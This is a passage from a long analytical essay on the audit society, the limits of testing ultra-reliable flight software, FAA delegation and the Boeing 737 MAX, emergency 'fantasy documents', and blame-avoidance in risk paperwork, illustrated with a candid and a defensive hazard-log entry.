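In *In Search of the Audit Society*, Bowerman, Raby and Humphrey (2000) tested Power's ideas by interviewing auditors, inspectors and the people they checked in health care, the police and schools. They concluded that audit was only one part of a "performance measurement society", which also included inspection and self-assessment. This affects which remedies would work. If teachers narrow their lessons because they fear inspectors, for example, a better audit won't help. Bowerman and colleagues also described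 public sector audit as increasingly questionable and doubted some of its claimed benefits. They disagreed with Power mainly about how much of the change to attribute to audit.

Maltby went further, objecting to Power's view that what audits "really" are matters less than how people use the idea. By that standard, Maltby argued, the audit society includes a personal trainer's audit of a client's muscles and a Scottish schools project in which children audit their snacks. Someone who counts uses of the word will see an explosion in auditing even if the practice has hardly changed.

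Power treats company audit as the model that other audits copied, but Maltby points out that English royal officials were auditing public money by the 1170s. When Britain abolished its old municipal corporations in 1974, a third of them still had elected or government-appointed auditors instead of professional accountants. Audits could also give ordinary people real information. In the mid-nineteenth century, cotton companies in Oldham had amateur auditors drawn from their shareholders and published the audited accounts in local newspapers.

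Maltby's most useful counterexample to the comfort thesis is a report that Nike, the sportswear company, commissioned from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. In 1997 the report revealed lethal dangers to workers at a factory in Vietnam. The case shows that auditors can report bad news about a company that is paying them, though a single case can't show how often they do.

Finally, Maltby argues that complaints about the audit society come from senior professionals, and calls them a "stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". This may be partly true, since professors and doctors feature prominently in the book and lost some of their independence in the reforms. But their motives don't determine whether their complaints were correct, and the same applies to someone who points out an omission from a hazard log.

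Some of Maltby's other charges fit the book less well, because Maltby was criticizing a short chapter that Power published in 1994 under the same title. The book gives a fuller history of financial auditing and examines universities, medicine and accounting firms in turn. Its evidence is still mostly examples and argument, and even Bruen found too little empirical support in places.

The most damaging criticism concerns how Power chose his evidence. Maltby cites a 2004 study of public sector management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues, who found that the role of audit had not grown dramatically and had even declined. They called the audit explosion thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they have the outcome the researcher wants to explain. For example, finding box-ticking in 20 audits that went wrong doesn't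 show that it caused the failures, because it might be just as common in audits that went well.

### Power's replies

*Second Thoughts* kept the main thesis. In his 2003 article *Evaluating the Audit Explosion*, Power admitted that systematic evidence for the thesis was limited and asked researchers to look for negative consequences. Maltby reasonably objects that researchers who look only for harm will repeat the original mistake.

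Power conceded more in a 2019 article, writing that the term "audit society" refers "imprecisely" to the growth of performance measurement and that the theory had no explicit model of how its effects arise inside organizations. He also argued that auditing is not inherently harmful and can make an organization take seriously something it would otherwise neglect, which is close to what Humphrey and Owen had wanted him to say. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?* (2022), Power asks whether the theory needs to change now that digital systems are blurring the line between accounting and surveillance.

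In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) addresses three weaknesses that critics had identified in his original book. It concentrated on the United Kingdom, tended to pick cases where the effects had already appeared, and had no theory of the mechanism that keeps those effects going. He responds with a model, developed since the book, of the audit trail and of how producing records changes the people who produce them.

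The model addresses the missing mechanism most directly. The British focus may be less of a problem because New Public Management went well beyond Britain. *The resilience of New Public Management*, the 2024 book that contains Power's chapter, presents evidence that the reforms have lasted 40 years and spread around the world. But the eight-country comparison suggests that the reforms sometimes spread without bringing the same audits or side effects.

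A better model can't fix the choice of cases. Researchers would need to choose a set of audits before knowing how they turned out, then count how many found real problems and how many merely reassured people. They would also need an independent way of knowing which problems existed. For the hazard log, a second team would have to search the site without reading the log, and the researchers would then compare the two lists.

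## The 1990s and 2000s: Checking the process when safety cannot be tested

Power thought that auditors check systems and procedures largely because this is cheap and gives people comfort. Engineers who certify airliners check the process for a reason unrelated to ritual. They can't run a flight-control computer long enough to find out whether it is safe, so they also have to consider how its developers built it.

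The usual target for an airliner's most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this is less extreme than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft each carry a system that only just meets the target, the chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system within 30 years is about one in ten, and each aircraft has many such systems.

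Software is especially hard to judge. It fails when an unusual combination of inputs reaches a mistake the programmers made, rather than by wearing out as a pump does. An engineer can load a bridge with twice the expected weight and infer that it will carry the normal weight, but there is no comparable way to overload a program.

### 525,000 years of testing

If a program fails at random, at a steady average rate of λ failures per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A program exactly at the limit, with an average of one failure per billion hours, would pass a billion-hour test 37% of the time. A slightly worse program would pass almost as often, so passing would be weak evidence that a program meets the limit. To be 99% confident that the failure rate is below the limit, engineers need a test that a program at the limit would pass only 1% of the time. For that,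 λt must equal the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, so the test must run for 4.6 billion hours, or roughly 525,000 years, without a failure.

Modest reliability targets are much easier to test. Showing with the same confidence that a program fails less than once per 10,000 hours takes about 46,000 hours of testing, which ten copies running at once could complete in just over six months.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined ways around this arithmetic, including testing many copies at once. They calculated that for a computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a test with 10,000 copies would still take 342 years. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

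Another approach is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In one set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

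Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions failed once in a million runs, and they failed independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in 1986 Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for every team, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. Measuring how often good versions fail together would require the same impossibly long test.

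Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can simulate far more hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… 20 years on*, accept that this helps, but point out that other doubts then become the main concern. For instance, the simulation may not match real flight, and the program that checks the results may be wrong.

### What a clean record is worth

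According to a second result in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article, someone who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing should give it a t / (t + s) chance of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To have an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing.

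The result depends on one mathematical way of describing ignorance, and a statistician could choose another. Littlewood and Strigini concede this but argue that no reasonable choice would close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

A stronger objection is that engineers are never wholly ignorant. They know who wrote the program, how it was written and how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini agree, and ask how much this knowledge would have to contribute. In their example, an engineer tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million without failing. The test adds so little confidence that the engineer must be almost convinced of this before it starts. Nearly all the confidence must come from other evidence, much of it about the development process.

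This limits what a pass can show, but a single failure in the first 1,000 hours would still be strong evidence that the program falls far short of the target.

### More critical software, more objectives

Aviation regulators dealt with the problem by classifying software according to the harm it could do. The main standard is DO-178, which the American advisory body RTCA writes jointly with its European counterpart. The drafters considered requiring a numerical failure rate for software but decided against it because the methods for estimating one did not, in words Littlewood and Strigini quote, "yield results in which confidence can be placed". The standard instead sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing software, and the number of objectives depends on the worst outcome a failure could cause.

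| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) | Objectives in DO-178C (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor, such as a routine change of flight plan | 28 | 26 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

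The objectives are also stricter at higher levels. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision, and at Level A they must show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. Under DO-178B, someone other than the developer has to confirm 25 of the 66 objectives at Level A and 14 of the 65 at Level B.

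Some of this produces property evidence, since the tests run the actual software. But meeting 66 objectives doesn't imply any particular failure rate, so the claim that the software will almost never fail is an inference from process. Littlewood and Strigini summed up the regulators' position as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and adopting "some other, insufficient method". Some readers called this a caricature. Others used the same mathematics to defend DO-178B, arguing that regulators were right not to demand a proof that nobody could give.

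Regulators can also avoid needing such a proof. Draft guidance for British nuclear inspectors in 1991 told them never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from a separate safeguard. Ladkin (2005) likewise advised engineers not to claim ultra-low failure rates they could not demonstrate. Such claims are harder to avoid for an aircraft that needs its computers throughout the flight.

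### When a good process implies a safe product

A foundry that makes bolts can break a sample from each batch and learn which furnace temperatures produce strong ones. An inspector who then checks the furnace log learns something about the bolts, because the foundry has measured the link between temperature and strength. Makers of critical software can't easily measure how their process affects safety, because failures are too rare to count. That rarity also makes process evidence most important, since they can't easily test safety directly.

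In *Software Safety: Why Is There No Consensus?* (2001), John McDermid and David Pumfrey of the University of York pointed out that safety standards disagree about which practices suit which level. They found little evidence that following a level's practices produces the failure rate the level is supposed to represent. In the same year, Andy German and Gavin Mooney reported on an analysis of avionics code that developers had already taken through Level A or Level B. They found no significant difference in defects between the two levels. This is a weak test of the standard as a whole because the two levels have nearly the same objectives. Comparing Level A with Level D would be a stronger test. The programming language made a much larger difference. C code had one defect in every 6 to 60 lines, while code in SPARK, a language designed for critical systems, had one in every 250. German and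 Mooney judged that only about 1% of the defects affected safety.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report from the US National Research Council, proposed instead that developers state explicitly what they claim about the software, give evidence for the claim, and have the expertise to choose their own methods. The evidence would come mainly from testing and analyzing the software itself. Process would still matter, for example in showing that the software on the aircraft is the software that engineers tested.

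Four years later, Littlewood and Strigini still found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. For example, they wrote that the use of mathematical proofs about programs had grown, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. They warned against "compliance-based schemes" that give companies little incentive to find out such things.

Even a perfect record offers limited reassurance about a development method. If we started out knowing nothing about the method, and all n of its products so far have met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes out of ten, the next product has a one in twelve chance of missing the target, and it would take 998 successes to reduce that to one in a thousand. It also takes years of service to establish that each earlier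 product was a success.

The formula assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a way to measure whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar enough to building one that controls it throughout the flight.

The developers must also have done what their records describe. This is the condition that a process audit can best check, provided the auditor looks beyond the paperwork, as HSE's offshore team did. Finally, the people who write the rules must learn of failures in service, or a process with a hidden weakness will keep producing the same mistake.

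### Judging the engineers

In *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009), a working paper that became the article *Trust and technology* (2010), John Downer, a sociologist who studies technology, argues that even ordinary tests of an aircraft depend on expert judgment. To check that a jet engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire dead birds into it from a cannon. Someone must decide how heavy the birds should be, where they should hit and how fast. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, chose 200 knots. The pilots' union doubted that this was the worst case, since aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replied that a faster bird can put less stress on the blades. Only specialists who know the engine well can settle such questions, and most of them work for the manufacturer.

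The FAA therefore authorizes some of the manufacturers' own engineers to act on its behalf. These designees, still paid by the manufacturer, oversee tests and confirm that designs meet the rules. There were about 3 designees for each FAA certification employee in 1980 and 11 by 1992. In 1993, Congress's auditors concluded that designees were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work. FAA staff had earlier delegated practically all of the certification of one Boeing 747 model's flight management computer because they didn't know the system well enough to contribute to the tests.

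In Downer's account, the FAA therefore judges the people who build the machines because it cannot judge the machines themselves. It reviews the qualifications and experience of designees, and its staff talk to engineers all the time, so they hear who is careful and who cuts corners. A British defense regulator described the same practice, saying that one organization might have some teams unfit to program a slot machine and others perfectly good at safety-critical work. Power's control of control also replaces a technical question with one about the organization, but Downer's regulators rely on personal knowledge that would be hard to put on a checklist.

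Downer also reverses one of Power's points. The FAA encourages the public to think that it tests aircraft objectively. Downer considers this misleading and undemocratic, but the image may protect the regulators' judgment. If the public knew how much depended on reputation and gossip, it might demand formal procedures for assessing engineers, which could work less well.

The obvious objection is that designees answer to both the manufacturer and the regulator. Several official reviews have argued in response that manufacturers want safe aircraft as much as the regulator does. A string of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s ruined the DC-10's reputation, and its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. Companies risk their survival on new aircraft and face pressure to finish them, and people are poor judges of their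 own designs. If self-interest were enough, nobody would need certification. Judging engineers also lacks the same evidence as judging processes, since nobody seems to have counted how often respected engineers approve bad designs.

### Why airliners are safe anyway

If neither tests nor process can establish such low failure rates, it is surprising that airliners achieve them. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains that engineers learned how reliable airliners are mostly by flying them. Manufacturers have refined the same basic design for about 70 years, investigated nearly every failure, and corrected what they found. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators traced the breakups to stress at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since. A regulator assessing a new model can start from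 the record of its predecessors and ask whether the changes are likely to make it less reliable.

This works only if designs change slowly. Manufacturers put computerized flight controls and composite materials into airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades, although both would have saved fuel. Downer contrasts this with Concorde, which was new in almost every respect. It made only about 50,000 flights, one of which ended in a fatal crash, a far worse rate than that of ordinary airliners. But a single crash is weak evidence, because an aircraft ten times safer would still have had about a 10% chance of at least one crash in that many flights.

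It can also be hard to say what counts as a small change. Downer acknowledges that other researchers found that many aviation engineers regarded composites as a radical innovation, and replies that this shows how conservative the industry is. But if composites can count both as evidence of stability and as a radical change, the theory needs a measure of novelty, which Littlewood and Strigini said software engineers lacked.

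In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) concludes that aviation's success should make us doubt the safety of other technologies that supposedly almost never fail. Nuclear reactors, for example, are too few and too varied to build up a comparable record, and the same worry applies to AI models that change greatly from one generation to the next.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

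The 737 had flown for half a century, so the MAX looked like the kind of gradual change that Downer describes. *Boeing 737 MAX*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, says the FAA used a more relaxed approval process, which assumed that new 737s were largely the same as the models it had already approved. But the MAX had larger engines mounted farther forward, which sometimes pitched the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to compensate, and the older 737s' record showed little about this system, the most important new part. *Corrupted Oversight*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, says Boeing made MCAS significantly more powerful late in the design and, citing the *New York Times*, that the FAA never independently assessed the system's risks before approving the aircraft.

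The FAA used to select the designees itself, but in 2005 it began letting qualified manufacturers choose them from their own staff. In Skift (2013), a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, warned that this was a slide toward self-certification. Brookings, in *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, says that delegating much of the MAX's certification to Boeing was a key part of the crisis. The MAX is therefore not a clean test of whether judging engineers works, because by then Boeing was doing much of the judging.

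The limits of testing do not excuse what happened either. A broken sensor is an ordinary fault that engineers can reproduce in a simulator in an afternoon. The Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when MCAS activated by mistake, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this, with all the cockpit alarms it would set off. Boeing could easily have collected this property evidence but did not. Some people blamed the pilots. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) quotes the US congressman Sam Graves, who said pilots trained in the United States could have handled both emergencies. Even if that is true, Boeing was selling the MAX to airlines around the world, and its safety assessment assumed that their pilots would cope.

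Of the factors in Downer's explanation, learning from failure should have helped most, but it came too slowly. According to POGO, FAA engineers realized after the first crash that they did not fully understand MCAS. The FAA and Boeing told pilots how to respond if the system malfunctioned, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

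Meanwhile, Congress had required the FAA to delegate more. Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019) describes a law, passed after the MAX's approval, that made the agency hand over the certification of almost every aspect of a new aircraft at the start of its development. Congress reversed much of this in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and must review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions about the most critical systems.

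In January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing and that Boeing had no record of its employees removing and refitting the panel. Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls this exactly the kind of error that a manufacturer's rules and inspections should catch. Process audits are also good at finding such errors, because an inspector can look for the bolts or notice the missing record. Downer suspects that Boeing's culture had changed and that the company was becoming less willing to make the expensive choices that had kept its aircraft safe, but cautions against drawing large conclusions from a few failures.

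## 1999–2011: Documents that protect an organization from blame

Between 1999 and 2011, several scholars argued that documents about danger often protect the people who write them from blame, whether or not they protect anyone else. Aircraft manufacturers learned to prevent crashes largely by studying earlier ones, but the public expects other organizations to plan for disasters so rare that hardly anyone has handled one.

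### Plans for disasters nobody can handle

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the American sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and huge oil spills. He called them "fantasy documents" because the planners promised to do things that nobody knew how to do. Oil executives, for example, promised to collect 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the ocean. In a review of the book, Guillén (2001) describes the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which covered who would replace managers who died and what transport would be available. Members of a congressional committee that examined the plan in the early 1980s asked who would be left to write or read letters.

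Clarke's more serious example is the plan to evacuate Long Island, near New York City, after an accident at a nuclear power plant. Moving hundreds of thousands of people off a crowded island would take a long time even if everyone stayed calm. The planners also had to assume that emergency workers would stay at their posts when their own families were in danger.

Organizations write such plans because many people demand them and few can accept the alternative. Guillén stresses that Clarke traces the plans to conflicts among companies, regulators, local governments, courts, consultants and protest groups, not to a scheming elite. A company that admitted it could not cope with a meltdown would give its opponents an argument for closing the plant, and a regulator that agreed would have to explain why it had allowed the plant to run.

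Planners make these documents believable by comparing the unknown disaster with a familiar one. An electricity company often deals with storms, so it knows how long repairs take and how many crews it needs. It then bases its plan for a reactor accident on its storm plan. The comparison turns an uncertainty, where nobody can estimate what will happen, into a risk that managers can calculate and declare acceptable. Clarke thinks the comparison is false. People can see a flood and usually know which way to escape, but they can't see radiation, and the wind may carry it along their escape route.

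BP's 582-page plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico, written in 2009, later became the best-known example. After BP's well blew out in April 2010, AP's *BP Spill Response Plans Severely Flawed* reported that the company had listed a wildlife expert who died in 2005 and included walruses among the Gulf's sensitive animals, though none live anywhere near it. Other oil companies had made the same mistakes because they had all copied from older plans for the Arctic. The walrus error suggests that nobody who knew the Gulf had read the plan closely, but it doesn't show that the rest of the plan was unworkable.

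Guillén's main criticism is that Clarke never settles what fantasy documents do to the organizations that write them. In some places, Clarke suggests that daily work carries on as before, which would make the plans another case of decoupling. Elsewhere he argues that people who believe in the plan become less watchful and put less effort into prevention. Guillén suspects that the plans do harm. A regulator would need to know, because a plan that makes people careless is worse than having no plan, rather than just a waste of the effort of writing it.

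Clarke also describes disasters in which realistic planning reduced the damage, so planning for rare events is not always fantasy. One way to tell whether a plan is realistic is to check when people last did what it describes, in a drill or a smaller accident, and at what scale.

### Managing the risk to oneself

In a 2004 lecture to accountants, *The Risk Management of Everything*, Michael Power distinguished an auditor's primary risk, that a company's accounts contain a serious misstatement, from the secondary risk that the misstatement will lead to lawsuits or ruin the auditor's reputation. A careful audit reduces both risks. But an auditor can also reduce the secondary risk alone, for example by adding a disclaimer, which leaves the accounts just as likely to be wrong. Power argued that professions, companies and government agencies were putting more and more effort into managing secondary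 risk.

Avoiding blame can make documents less useful. Power noted that university references for students had become blander and less informative over the years. Employers stopped relying on them and hired consultants to investigate applicants instead. The press expected Britain's new money laundering rules to lead accountants and lawyers to flood the authorities with reports, because nobody would blame them for reporting too much. The police would then find it harder to tell which reports mattered.

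Power thought honest judgment had become risky because a reasonable judgment can still turn out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor decides that a patient's headache is harmless, and such decisions are right 999 times out of 1,000. In the one case where the doctor is wrong, a lawyer can make the decision look careless. A doctor who orders a scan for everyone is safe from that charge, although the scans cost money and delay other patients. Power thought it was completely rational for individuals to protect themselves and did not blame them for it. He also saw that no person or profession could sensibly stop alone. If other teachers all write bland praise, a good student may lose the job because of a single frank reference.

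In 1995 Shell planned to sink the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the Atlantic because it had calculated that this would do the least environmental harm. It had not explained this to the public, and a campaign against the plan led drivers to boycott its filling stations, particularly in Germany. The boycott showed companies that being right about the primary risk might not be enough to protect their reputation. They concluded that almost anything could damage it and therefore had to be managed.

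For a company whose main asset is its name, the distinction between primary and secondary risk may seem artificial. Power accepted this but replied that individual employees still worry about being blamed. His evidence for the general trend was thin. He opened the lecture by looking through 20 years of accounting magazines and called his observations "impressionistic".

Power predicted that auditors' reports would settle into standard, defensive wording, but he described a possible exception. After the Enron scandal, the United States required auditors to give an opinion on whether companies' financial controls were effective, a question the Cadbury code had left vague in Britain. According to a seminar Power cites, the American securities regulator expected 20% of these opinions to contain some reservation. If so, a law that requires auditors to answer a direct question can produce reports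 that do more than reassure.

Power doubted that changing the liability laws would do much by itself, because defensive habits had become part of how organizations worked. He wanted "safe havens" where professionals could give honest opinions, and he wanted the public to accept that some of those opinions would be wrong. Dishonest professionals would still face punishment. He admitted that the proposal was idealistic and underdeveloped.

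### How regulation creates risks for the regulator

Regulators also have reputations to protect. Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell (2006), in *A theory of risk colonization*, distinguish societal risks, which threaten the public and the environment, from institutional risks, which threaten the organizations that regulate them. They argue that efforts to manage societal risks create institutional risks, which then influence what regulators do about the danger to the public. Rothstein explains the process in an LSE magazine article (2006).

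Suppose a food safety agency has too few inspectors, and some slaughterhouses break the rules when nobody is watching. Under a loose system, few people notice. In the early 1990s, for example, British regulators failed to enforce slaughterhouse controls meant to contain BSE, or mad cow disease. The government responds to such a failure by requiring the agency to set targets, record every missed inspection and submit to audits. The agency may now miss fewer inspections, but each one it misses is on record, and a journalist or a court can use it against the agency.

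To defend itself, the agency starts to describe its work in terms of risk. It sends inspectors to the most dangerous slaughterhouses and explains that there is a small chance of trouble at the others. A failure that would once have looked like incompetence now looks like something the agency predicted. Focusing on the most dangerous sites may also be a better use of inspectors. But if children die after eating meat from a "low-risk" slaughterhouse, few people will be satisfied to hear that the probability was small.

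The agency then begins to manage the threat to itself directly. It may run campaigns to explain its decisions or create new categories of risk to track. HSE, for example, developed a category called "societal concerns" for subjects such as children's activity centres, which it thought companies managed well but which worried the public. Each new category creates new targets, and so new ways to fail, which restarts the cycle. Rothstein's article describes how probation, mental health care and child welfare became problems of risk management as governments held agencies responsible for failures.

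Officials can also misjudge the threat to themselves. Rothstein mentions local councils that removed hanging flower baskets although none had caused an accident. He also points to a rise in caesarean births while legal claims against the health service were falling. But caesareans can increase for many reasons besides fear of lawsuits.

The theory suggests that regulators have their own reason to want a document proving that they asked all the usual questions, because a regulator that accepts a safety case shares the blame if the platform explodes. The company and the regulator may then both be satisfied with a document that protects them, even if neither has learned much about the platform.

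Rothstein accepts that managing institutional risk can help the public if it leads regulators to make more robust decisions. He also calls the theory an idealized model, in which someone records and investigates every gap. Real regulators face less consistent scrutiny, and some adopt the language of risk without changing what they do.

### Presentation, delegation and protocol

Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes three types of strategy that officials use to avoid blame. Presentational strategies influence how people see a failure. Officials can try to win the argument, declare the matter closed, change the subject or keep a low profile. Agency strategies influence who is responsible, usually by delegating the work. Policy strategies influence what the organization does, so that there is less to blame it for.

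A company could use all three in a safety case. It could open with its good accident record, which is presentation. It could hire consultants to write the case, so that if a hazard is missed, the company can blame the consultants and they can blame the company for withholding information. It could also follow a protocol that replaces its engineers' judgment with a standard list of hazards, which would protect the engineers as a checklist protects an auditor. Using the same list as every other company gives further protection, because it is hard to single out one company for doing what they all do.

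In a review of Hood's book, Massey describes Hood's explanation for why officials put so much effort into avoiding blame. People tend to weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain, which psychologists call negativity bias. A safety manager gets a great deal of blame for an explosion but little credit for preventing one.

A defensive act can still be useful. *Book Review*, a review in a public policy journal, gives the example of an agency director who responds to a failure by handing some responsibilities to an advisory board. The board may deflect future blame and also make the agency work better, and Hood asks whether the director's motive always matters. The motive matters less than the result, but it may help predict how the director will respond to an expensive recommendation, since a director who set up the board only for protection has more reason to ignore it.

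### One hazard, two entries

Suppose a company stores acid in a tank with an unreliable level gauge. An engineer who wants to warn the next shift might write this entry in the hazard log:

> Tank 4 can overflow while we fill it. The gauge stuck twice in January, both times in frost. The alarm uses the same gauge, so it would not have sounded. We have ordered a separate float switch, due on 12 March. Until then, check the sight glass every 15 minutes and stop the pump at 85%. I don't know whether one person can manage this at night. Ask Priya Nair, who runs the night shift.

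A manager who is thinking about a future inquiry might write this instead:

> There is potential for loss of containment at storage vessels. The company maintains level instruments in line with Procedure 7 and industry good practice. Operators receive appropriate training and must remain vigilant during transfers. Competent persons have reviewed the risk and consider it as low as reasonably practicable. This assessment reflects the information available at the time.

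Everything in the manager's entry may be true. The two entries differ in these ways:

| | Engineer's entry | Manager's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Tank 4 | "Storage vessels" |
| Past trouble | Gauge stuck twice, in frost | None mentioned |
| Weak point | Gauge and alarm fail together | None mentioned |
| What to do | Check every 15 minutes, stop at 85% | "Remain vigilant" |
| Who knows more | Priya Nair | "Competent persons" |
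| Doubts | One person may not cope at night | A general disclaimer |
| Reason for confidence | A new switch, with a delivery date | A procedure and "good practice" |

The most revealing difference between the entries is how easily each could be proved wrong. An electrician could check in a few minutes whether the alarm depends on the gauge. The manager's entry would remain true even if the gauge had been stuck for a year, and the manager could reuse it for any other tank. The instruction to "remain vigilant" also shifts blame to the night shift, because an overflow can be taken as evidence that someone was not vigilant.

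These signs are useful for reading any assurance document, including those that AI developers publish, but they don't prove bad faith. The manager may have been in a hurry or followed a template, and the engineer's warning may be in the maintenance records. Specific wording doesn't guarantee accuracy either. BP's Gulf plan was full of names and phone numbers, some of which were wrong, so readers still have to check such details.

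The engineer's entry is also more dangerous for the company to have on file. If the tank overflows on 1 March, the entry proves that the company knew the alarm might fail and kept filling the tank anyway, while the manager's entry proves very little.

### Does defensive paperwork pay?

Some of the best evidence on this question comes from American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers which policies to adopt. Employers responded by creating grievance procedures, anti-harassment policies and formal evaluations. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) argue that courts gradually adopted employers' idea of compliance. In a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges increasingly treated the existence of a policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated.

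The researchers called this deference, and counted it only when a judge relied on a policy without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) traced the trend and its consequences in the same opinions. In the trial courts, 20 to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s involved deference, rising to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

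In a 2000 case, an employee of Baccarat complained that her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told employees to report harassment to their immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser, and gave them no protection from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but ruled for the company, on the grounds that "any reasonable policy will do".

Employees usually lost when judges deferred. For each policy that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower, after adjusting for the type of case and other factors. The odds were about 70% lower for each policy that a judge examined and found adequate, so an unexamined policy protected the employer almost as well. An employee with an otherwise average chance of winning something (43%) would have had about a 20% chance if the judge had deferred to one policy.

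But judges might have decided for the employer on other grounds and mentioned the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues found that the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and that it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees. The pattern also held for employers' requests to end a case before trial, when judges are not allowed to draw inferences against the employee. These results make it less likely that judges deliberately used the policy as an excuse, but Krieger and colleagues accept that they can't establish what caused the rulings.

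It is also possible that employers with formal policies discriminate less, in which case judges would be right to give the policies some weight. The study did not measure whether the rulings were correct. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research that found many common measures, such as diversity training, did little for women and minorities, while hiring and promotion goals helped when employers had to answer for them. To tell whether an employer's policy is the kind that helps, a judge must therefore look at how it works.

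Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when ruling on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motives. By analogy, paperwork should protect a company best on claims that are hard to check, where Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts the widest gap between document and work. But a safety case can also attract blame. The inquiry into the Nimrod crash criticized by name the people who had written the aircraft's safety case.

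Defensive paperwork can also benefit a manager but harm the company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer's candid entry reduces the yearly chance of an overflow from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200, because the night shift acts on it. If the tank overflows anyway, the company pays $20 million in damages, because the entry proves that it knew about the gauge. With the manager's vaguer entry, it would pay $10 million. The company should prefer the candid entry, which has an expected cost of $100,000 a year, compared with $200,000 for the vague one. But suppose the manager has an 80% chance of being fired after an overflow if the candid entry is on file, and a 10% chance if the vague one is. The manager's yearly chance of being fired is then 0.4% with the candid entry and 0.2% with the vague one, so the company can end up with the vague entry against its own interests.

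Avoiding blame may not protect a reputation. *Taking the Fall Beats Shifting Blame*, a summary of research on elected leaders, reports that the public judged leaders more favorably when they accepted responsibility for a crisis than when they blamed someone else. Companies may find this harder to do, since an admission of responsibility can become evidence in a lawsuit.

### How blame makes people careful

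The main reply to these theories is that blame also prevents accidents. Massey points out in a review of Hood that people who fear blame are less willing to bend health and safety rules. An operator who would be blamed for an overflow has a good reason to check the sight glass. Hood argues that blame can also help establish who is responsible for what, which is useful when several people have each assumed that someone else was watching the gauge.

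Power's safe havens would weaken this incentive if they also protected carelessness. A compromise would be to protect people who honestly report a problem, even one they caused, and punish those who hide one. The engineer could then write the candid entry without fear, while a manager who knew about the gauge and left it out would risk punishment.

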